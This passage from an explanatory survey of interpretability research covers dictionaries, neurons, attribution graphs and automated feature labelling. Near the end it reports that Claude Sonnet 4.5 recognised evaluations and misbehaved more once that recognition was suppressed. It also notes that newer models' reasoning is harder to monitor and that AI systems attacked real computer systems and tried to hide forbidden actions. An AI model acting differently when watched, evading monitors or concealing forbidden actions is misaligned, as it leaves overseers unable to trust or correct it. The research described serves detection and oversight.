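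*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, provides dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models. In the 27-billion-parameter model, each layer's dictionary has about 82,000 features, and each feature needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 5,120 entries each. A layer's dictionary therefore has 2 × 5,120 × 82,000 ≈ 840 million parameters, and the dictionaries for all 64 layers have about 54 billion, twice as many as the model itself. The team also trained a second set that allows more features to be active at once.

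Separate dictionaries for each layer also repeat the same concept as it passes through the model. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by learning one dictionary that imitates all the MLPs together, with features that can write to several layers. McDougall and colleagues note that the number of parameters then grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

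### What the dictionaries miss

The most direct measure of a dictionary's quality is its reconstruction error. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A more demanding test replaces the activations with the reconstruction during a forward pass and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. When Gao and co-authors did this with GPT-4, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

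In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that the best dictionaries of the time usually did even more damage than that, for just a single layer. He argued that papers had made the damage look small by reporting it as a change in loss, the average of −log p for the correct next token. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than an equal increase from 4.5 to 5.0. Gao agreed with measuring the damage in computation, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right conversion is hard to find. Newer dictionaries have better training methods, but McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem how much their dictionaries miss and how much it matters.

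The unexplained part can include concepts that the model has. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and co-authors found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features. About 65% of those features never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, so a larger dictionary isn't guaranteed to capture the missing concepts.

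A larger dictionary may also divide the concepts differently. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, which researchers call feature splitting. Splitting is harmless if the specific features only refine the general one, but the sparsity penalty can also stop the general feature from activating where it should. David Chanin and co-authors showed in 2024 that a feature for words beginning with a certain letter may fail to activate on particular words that begin with it. If a word such as "short" has its own feature, the autoencoder can add the direction for "begins with S" to that feature and avoid the sparsity penalty for activating a second one. A user who reads the general feature as "begins with S" will then be wrong about "short", and nothing in the dictionary will indicate the mistake.

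Two training runs on the same data produce different dictionaries. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that the runs shared only 30% of their features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) counted matches between runs for transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. The last column is calculated from their counts.

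| Features in the transcoder | Features with a strong match in another run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% |

The dictionary grows about 32-fold while the number of repeatable features only doubles. The repeatable features are active more often than the rest, so they account for 14% of activity even in the largest transcoder. Still, most of the features gained by enlarging the dictionary depend on the random initialization. Many of the repeatable features closely match a single neuron, including 7,600 of the 9,800 in the smallest transcoder and just under half in the largest. Readable features also don't establish that a dictionary has captured learned structure, since dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can score well on common measures.

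In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether an imperfect dictionary could still be useful. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. A linear probe on the raw activations did this almost perfectly, while a classifier using a single dictionary feature did much worse. A classifier combining about twenty features worked on familiar prompts but generalised less well than the probe. Training the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap.

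Other comparisons gave similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite an earlier study in which sparse autoencoders did no better than logistic regression on 113 classification tasks, and *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that simple baselines outperformed them on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the DeepMind team confirmed that it had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, though it hoped others would find the new suite useful.

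These results concern tasks in which the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. A dictionary can help when neither is true. The Qwen team had a model that sometimes mixed Chinese into answers to English prompts. They ranked the features by activation on one such answer and found a feature for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the mixing. The dictionary was useful here as a source of hypotheses, although the symptom already suggested what kind of feature to expect.

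### Going back to neurons

Using neurons as the units of analysis requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error, and several studies from 2026 suggest that the field gave up on them too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described with as few active MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a single linear map to correct the result. This changed the model's predictions less than substituting a transcoder did, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct apparently has little effect on the model's predictions.

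Transcoders were better than neurons at capturing narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, then checked whether the text that activated each unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder and in almost none for the neurons. The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but the neurons' weaker activations were harder.

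Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, make the strongest case for neurons so far. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Anyone can download the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so others can check the results independently.

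Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A shared expert also runs on every token. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero on each forward pass, the loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that the model relies mainly on strong activations, which are also the easiest for people to interpret.

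Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on the scale, as Bushnaq argued about dictionaries. If the loss started at 2.0, it rose to 2.058. On the curve that DeepMind published in 2022 for its Chinchilla models, that rise is equivalent to training the model with about a third of the computation. This conversion is rough, since the starting loss is invented and the curve comes from older models. The result compares well with the equivalent tenfold reduction in computation for GPT-4, particularly because the neuron test changed every layer and the GPT-4 test only one. But an average over ordinary text can hide a complete failure on a rare task, and the test doesn't establish that anyone can interpret the remaining 7.8%.

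inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and found that the headline figure depends on what counts as a neuron. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, but it also left the shared expert untouched. Including the shared expert's neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the active neurons compete for places in one ranking, the model needs 12% of them to keep the increase in loss at 2.9%.

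Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9%, or about 14,000, and the largest needs 21.5%, or about 286,000. A dictionary that activates 100 features in each of the largest model's 62 layers describes a token with 6,200 features, though with more error. Reading neurons avoids the expense of training dictionaries, but in a large dense model it can leave many more parts to interpret for each token.

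inneratom-ai also questions whether experts make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so its neurons may seem specialised because the router has already sorted the text. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm produced neurons that looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

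### What the descriptions predict

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output. They grouped its activations into "modes", each with its own computational role. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and further tests measured what another model could predict from the description alone. One description is of a neuron that fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" in text about wealth inequality.

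Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This rules out empty or plainly wrong descriptions, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on passages about the wealth of "the 1%", the description "economics" would also separate most of them from random text, yet it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on an article about interest rates. Accuracy on a balanced test can also overstate how well a description would work in practice. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge misclassifies 5% of both activating and non-activating passages, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

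A harder test is to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then inserted activations that a model had simulated from the description. In passages where the neuron was highly active, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This is better evidence than the first test gives, because the simulated values have to work inside the model. However, the 73% is not a share of all the damage. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be undone, the simulation would have undone 0.058. The figure also leaves out weak activations and doesn't show how errors would add up if simulations replaced thousands of neurons at once.

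Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that merely summarised the best examples in the collection would probably not allow this. Even so, the result shows only that the described pattern is enough to activate the neuron, and other patterns may activate it too. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

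### The dispute over what counts as one meaning

In the companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata goes further than the study and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for most polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, started the OpenAI project that could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. He argues that a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then adds related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 detects V shapes. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

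*I Can See Everything*, a largely favourable commentary, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and the standard also changed. The closest comparison is a new audit of GPT-2 XL, in which Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons, the Hindustan Times reports. With a sample of that size, chance could move the figure by about four percentage points in either direction. The result depends much more on who decides that several triggers amount to one meaning, and how. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages vary with how he treats weak activations and defines "one thing".

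Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He said that the essay's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Cammarata's interpretation, V shapes, does predict more than "cats and cars" would, since it also covers fox faces and V-shaped flames. But a sufficiently abstract description can cover almost any list of examples, so it also has to predict new cases, including ones where the neuron should not activate.

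A neuron can also have unrelated triggers but a single effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its triggers make it polysemantic, even though its output is consistent. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports part of Cammarata's claim without depending on Goodfire's audit, but only for what neurons output, which is an easier test to pass than one based on what makes them fire.

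Even a complete set of good descriptions might not be enough for safety. In the Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Nobody would find the plan by reading either description. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tests on ordinary text can miss those situations, whatever their average accuracy.

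The practical results are weaker than the essay suggests but better than earlier pessimists expected. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the kind of baseline that also beat sparse autoencoders. Neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

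### Dividing the weights

Neurons and dictionary features both describe activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights that produce them. A version that Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published in 2025 writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term reads the input along one direction v and writes its output along one direction u. A small auxiliary network estimates how much each term matters for each input. Training then scales down the terms estimated to be unimportant by random amounts and penalises any change in the model's output. Another penalty keeps the number of important terms low. If the method works, only a few terms matter for a given prompt, and each performs one part of the model's computation. The terms must add up to the original weights, so the decomposition leaves no remainder, unlike a dictionary.

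This method also requires a lot of computation, because it has to learn thousands of terms for every matrix and run the model repeatedly with different terms turned down. The 2025 experiments used toy networks whose correct decomposition was already known, so the answers were easy to check, but the results are little evidence of how the method would perform on models with billions of parameters.

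Reading the weights one at a time is not a workable alternative in an ordinary, dense network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found an understandable explanation of when a weight matters for almost none of the individual weights in dense models, but for a substantial share of those in models trained with most weights forced to zero. These sparse models have to be trained from scratch, and Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced them in 2025, estimated that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

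## The cost of finding and reading circuits

A good description of every neuron or feature would not explain how they work together. To explain why a model answers "Austin" to the Dallas prompt, a researcher must find the parts that produce the answer and the connections between them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use "circuit" only for a minimal set of parts and connections that performs a task.

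GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144. Each head is either in a given circuit or outside it, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, before counting MLPs or connections. Testing a billion sets a second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

Researchers therefore test parts one at a time. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and found a circuit of 26 heads. The following year, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards, removing one connection at a time and leaving it out if the output barely changes. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections. Each test requires a forward pass, so the search takes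 tens of thousands of passes.

The number of tests grows quickly with the size of the model and the level of detail. The table assumes a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a model with 100 billion parameters and 80 layers, each with 80 heads and 41,000 neurons. One forward pass then takes about half a second on the chip from the earlier calculation.

| Parts to patch | Runs | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
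| Each head, at all positions together | 6,400 | 53 minutes |
| Each head at each position | 6.4 million | 37 days |
| Each neuron at each position | 3.3 billion | 52 years |

These figures are for one pair of prompts, and researchers usually want an average over many.

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda described a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all of these effects together. Let m(a) be the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento" on the Oakland prompt when one activation has the value a. That activation is a_O on the ordinary Oakland run and a_D on the Dallas run. Activation patching runs the model with a_D in place and measures m(a_D) − m(a_O). The gradient at a_O gives the slope of m at that point, and following the slope all the way to a_D gives an estimate:

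m(a_D) − m(a_O) ≈ (a_D − a_O) · ∇m(a_O)

The estimated effect is the gradient times the change in the activation. Suppose the activation has two entries and goes from (1, 0) on the Oakland run to (3, 2) on the Dallas run, and the gradient is (0.5, 2). The estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 5.

One forward pass on each prompt gives both values of every activation, and one backward pass on the Oakland run gives every gradient. For the model in the table, this takes about two seconds, whether the parts are heads or neurons. The same idea works for connections if the researcher multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. In 2023, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy reported that this version recovered known circuits better than ACDC.

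The estimate fails where the slope changes between the two values. Attention is the main cause, because a head's attention weights come from a softmax, which flattens out once one word has nearly all the attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between two words, and the first word's score is 8 higher than the second's. The first word then gets 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 99.97%, of the attention. If patching makes its score 2 lower than the second's, its share falls to 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points. Attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.3 percentage points, because the slope at the original scores is about 0.0003 per unit of score.

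Cancellation causes a different error. Suppose an activation raises the score by 5 through one route and lowers it by 4 through another, so its true effect is 1. If the estimate for the second route overstates the drop by a quarter, giving −5, the total is zero and the search discards a part that matters.

János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed remedies for both errors in 2024. They recompute the softmax exactly when a patch affects attention, and they repeat the backward pass with a different layer blocked each time, so that the same two routes don't always cancel. A model with 80 layers needs about 80 backward passes, still far fewer than millions of runs. Researchers can then patch only the parts with the largest estimated effects. None of this helps when either of two parts can do the job alone. Changing just one then has no effect, so a search that scores parts separately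 can miss both even if every score is exact.

### From features to a graph

A circuit of heads and whole MLPs can be small and still explain little, because it doesn't specify what information the parts pass on. A circuit of features would be more informative, but tracing one feature to another through an MLP is difficult. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that a sparse autoencoder's features typically combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A researcher must either include all those neurons, which makes the circuit intractably large, or accept a description that mixes the MLP's general behavior with its behavior on one input. Their solution, the transcoder, replaces the MLP's computation with a small number of active features, so a researcher can follow connections from feature to feature.

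*Circuit Tracing* extended this approach to all the MLPs of an 18-layer model. Lindsey and colleagues then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. For each prompt, they build a local replacement model that keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed. They also add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. The error nodes guarantee that the replacement gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. When Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues left out the error nodes in the 18-layer model, its top prediction stayed the same only about half the time.

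Fixing the attention patterns also simplifies the mathematics. Between one feature and the next, the local replacement model only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. The input to feature t is therefore a sum over its sources s, which are earlier features, error nodes and the words of the prompt:

z_t = b_t + Σ_s a_s w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the strength of the source, w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt, and b_t is a constant. The product a_s w_{s→t} is the weight of the arrow from s to t, and an attribution graph is the collection of these arrows. Unlike attribution patching, this calculation is exact within the local replacement model, but replacing the original model with it introduces an approximation.

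The graphs are large even for short prompts. With 50 active features per token and layer, a 20-token prompt in an 18-layer model produces 18,000 active features, and up to 160 million pairs of them could be connected by an arrow. A 1,000-token prompt in a 60-layer model with 100 active features per token and layer produces 6 million features and about 2 × 10¹³ pairs. Finding all the arrows into one feature takes a backward pass, so a complete graph of the longer prompt would need millions of passes. Researchers therefore compute and keep only the parts with the most influence on the output.

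The graph also doesn't explain why a head attended to one word and not another, because the attention patterns are copied from the original run. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers published a way to split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. This fills in part of the missing explanation but adds many more terms. With 100 relevant features at each position, a single score splits into 10,000 terms.

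### The Dallas graph and its test

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has both a two-step path through features for "Texas" and a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin". Another path leads from "capital" to features that promote the names of capitals, including "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps on this prompt, alongside the shortcut.

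This explanation describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, which left less room to adjust the explanation to fit the results. They suppressed each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the features that promote a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features that promote a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

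They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from the Oakland version of the prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" could not produce that answer. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but the new features had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

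Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Drawing causal conclusions about the original run from those changes is a separate problem.

A cross-layer transcoder can also get the number of steps wrong. Suppose one layer of the real model computes A and a later layer computes B from A. Since the transcoder's features can write to several layers, it can learn a single early feature that supplies both A and B. This uses one fewer active feature, so training may favour it, and the graph will then have one step where the model has two. Lindsey and colleagues use the term "mechanistic unfaithfulness" for the general problem of a chain in the graph that doesn't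 exist in the model. The swap to California is good evidence for the Texas step, but the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" could be partly an artefact of this kind.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and they didn't choose the prompts at random. They write that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the research that understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

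Some of the successes surprised the researchers. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". They had assumed that the model would look for a rhyme when it reached the last word. The graph instead traced the choice to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break. Altering these features changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words. A missing step in a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't take that step.

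Longer tasks are a greater problem because each graph explains the choice of only one token. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, and each graph takes three hours to read. Reading a graph for every token would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 working years. A researcher could read only the important graphs, but would need some other way to find where the decision was made.

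*Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* documents an open-source tool that now lets more people make these graphs. The tool computes them for any model that already has transcoders, displays them in a browser and lets users test them by changing features. The need for transcoders limits the size of the model, since the compute required for cross-layer transcoders rises quickly as models grow. Circuits made of neurons would not need transcoders, and they would be easier to read if Cammarata is right that most neurons already have one main meaning.

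Researchers may also be able to use connections between features without reading a whole graph. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing that feature will steer the model's behaviour. Researchers could use such predictions to test fewer features by experiment.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

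Faster computers and better shortcuts may not be enough to find the smallest circuit. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of the search are intractable for MLPs. In one version, the goal is to find the smallest set of neurons that reproduces the network's output on a given input when the rest are removed. This problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it could also be used to quickly solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. As with exact Shapley values, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

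Requiring the circuit to work on every input makes the problem harder, because even checking one candidate then means searching through the inputs. Adolfi and co-authors also showed that many versions of the problem stay hard even when the network has few layers, the circuit is small, or an approximate answer is enough.

They found that more modest questions can be easy. Suppose a researcher wants a circuit that works and contains at least one part it can't do without. The researcher can put the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in any order and test the first 72. If they are enough, the next test uses the first 36, and if not, the first 108. After at most eight tests, halving the range this way finds a number k such that the first k heads are enough but the first k − 1 are not, so head k is indispensable to that circuit. But the circuit may contain many useless heads, and a different order may give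 a different circuit.

These are worst-case results. Their proofs use networks whose weights encode hard puzzles, and nothing suggests that training on text produces such networks. People can find a useful circuit without an exhaustive search, as they did with the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, but they usually can't prove that it is the smallest. That model has about 3 × 10²⁸ other sets of 26 heads, and a search that tests parts one at a time covers almost none of them. So the theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they are little help in predicting how often a good shortcut will succeed on a trained model.

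### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that applies to every kind of explanation. They show that four conditions cannot all hold:

- the model works in a complex environment
- it performs well there
- people can interpret the explanation
- the explanation is completely faithful to the model's behaviour

Here, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program, given the explanation and any prompt, can calculate the probabilities of the model's outputs to any desired precision. Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang use length as a stand-in. A short explanation can still be baffling, but nobody can take in one that is too long. An interpretable explanation is therefore impossible if a short one is.

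To measure the complexity of the environment, they use Kolmogorov complexity, K(y | x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces the desired answer y from the prompt x. Data compression gives an intuition for the result. Let e be a completely faithful explanation and q(y | x) the probability the model gives to the desired answer. Anyone who has e can calculate q, and a standard compression method can then store y in about −log₂ q(y | x) bits. The explanation and those bits together are enough to recover y from x, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does the same. Averaged over prompts and answers, this gives

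|e| + E[−log₂ q(y | x)] ≥ E[K(y | x)] − small terms

The second term on the left is small when the model performs well, and the right-hand side is large when the environment is complex. When both conditions hold, the length of the explanation, |e|, must be large.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the desired answers have an average complexity of 20,000 bits, and that a good model reduces this to 5,000. A completely faithful explanation then needs at least 15,000 bits, or about 1,900 characters at 8 bits each, which fits on a page. The bound for a single answer can never be much larger than the answer's own length, because a program can always produce the answer by storing a copy of it. The bound rises for long outputs, or if a million prompts and their answers count as one input and one output. For a chatbot that writes short replies, the inequality alone doesn't rule out a readable explanation.

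The theorem also concerns behaviour, not mechanism. An explanation that predicts every output would satisfy the definition even if it described a different computation from the model's own. A circuit diagram for the Dallas prompt isn't meant to predict the answers to other prompts, so the theorem does not count against it. Suzuki and Wang similarly advise researchers to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application, and regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

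### Training a model to have small circuits

A developer could also train a model to have small circuits from the start. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with weight-sparse transformers. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand weights nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, so the model is less likely to spread a computation over thousands of them.

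They measured the effect on 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it when every other part was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar prediction error.

The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to follow completely. In the first MLP, one neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. Gao and co-authors checked that the model could still do the task with only these parts and could not do it without them.

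Gao and co-authors estimate that a sparse model needs at least 100 times the computation of a dense model of similar ability, so matching a dense model that cost $100 million to train would cost at least $10 billion. Making the sparse models larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability, but Gao and co-authors had not been able to keep the circuits small beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Closing a quotation mark is also a much simpler task than the ones people want explained.

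They also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one, by training maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. A researcher could then change a readable part of the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. This would avoid replacing the dense model, but the results were preliminary, and the translation adds another source of error.

### Two laboratories change their aims

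Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and colleagues write that the progress of such work, including their own, had disappointed them. Dictionaries still had substantial errors, with no sign that these would go away. When an intervention removes one part of a network, later parts compensate, so experiments don't give clean results. Much of what models now do involves long reasoning, tools and many turns of conversation, which existing methods handle badly. The team also saw no sign that models built to be interpretable would become cheap enough for frontier use.

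The DeepMind team proposes instead to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first. Their example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model misbehaved in 0% of the tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of prompts as a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted it during the tests. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the pair of prompts, despite years of investment in them. Lindsey's team got this result without finding a circuit and with only a partial understanding of the model, although the DeepMind team warns that side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out in experiments like this.

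The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not argue that it should stop. It wants researchers to judge this work by results on tasks, not by how accurately it reconstructs activations. Under this standard, researchers would have discovered the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders sooner. The standard could also discourage work whose uses nobody can foresee, and a short task can't show whether a method would eventually explain a whole model. The team prefers work that produces useful results within about ten years, partly because it thinks very capable AI could arrive soon.

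Anthropic, which developed attribution graphs, made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies of models at other levels of abstraction.

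Lindsey's first reasons concern urgent needs. Developers want to catch misaligned behaviour during training and use, but reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to do so. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that inspect activations directly could detect misaligned behaviour that the written reasoning doesn't reveal.

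Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such an incident want to know what led the model to act as it did in a single run, which requires much less than a map of the whole model. But the run may contain thousands of steps, and an attribution graph covers only one token in one step.

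## Explanations written by other models, or by the model itself

Nobody can read thousands of steps feature by feature, or label a million dictionary entries by hand. Researchers increasingly give this work to language models, which describe features, translate activations into sentences, and plan and run experiments. A model under study can also write out its own reasoning. All this text is easy to produce, so most of the effort goes into checking whether it is true.

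### Labelling features automatically

Most automatic labelling follows a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. One model reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short description. A second model gets only the description and some test passages, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

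r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² ]

Here ā and s̄ are averages over the test tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means they are unrelated.

A vague label, such as "economics" for a neuron that fires on "the 1%", can score well if the test text contains few near misses. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on the names of US state capitals and 0 on everything else. The test text has 100 tokens, of which five are state capitals and one is another place name. The label "US state capitals" scores 1. The label "place names" makes one wrong prediction and scores 0.91. If the text had 15 other place names instead of one, the same label would score only 0.46.

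*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes agents that write adversarial test cases for a label and revise the label when it fails. By default, they use 24 cases and aim for 80% accuracy, or at least 20 correct predictions. A label that is right only 65% of the time would pass one test by luck about 4% of the time, and each further round would raise the probability that it passes at least once.

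Even a perfect account of when a feature is active can leave out how the feature affects the model's output. The capitals feature might make a comma more likely, because text often continues as in "Austin, Texas", yet the description "US state capitals" would still score 1. In 2023, Jing Huang and co-authors tested the highest-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They found many errors and little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the descriptions suggested. In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh and co-authors wrote descriptions based on the words that a feature makes more likely. These predicted a feature's effects better than descriptions of what activates it, and combining the two worked best.

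Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, estimated in 2024 that an open model could label 1.5 million features for about $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent each. The total cost grows with the number of features. Testing what each feature does costs more because it requires intervening on the model, and most labels in use have never been tested this way.

### Asking questions about an activation

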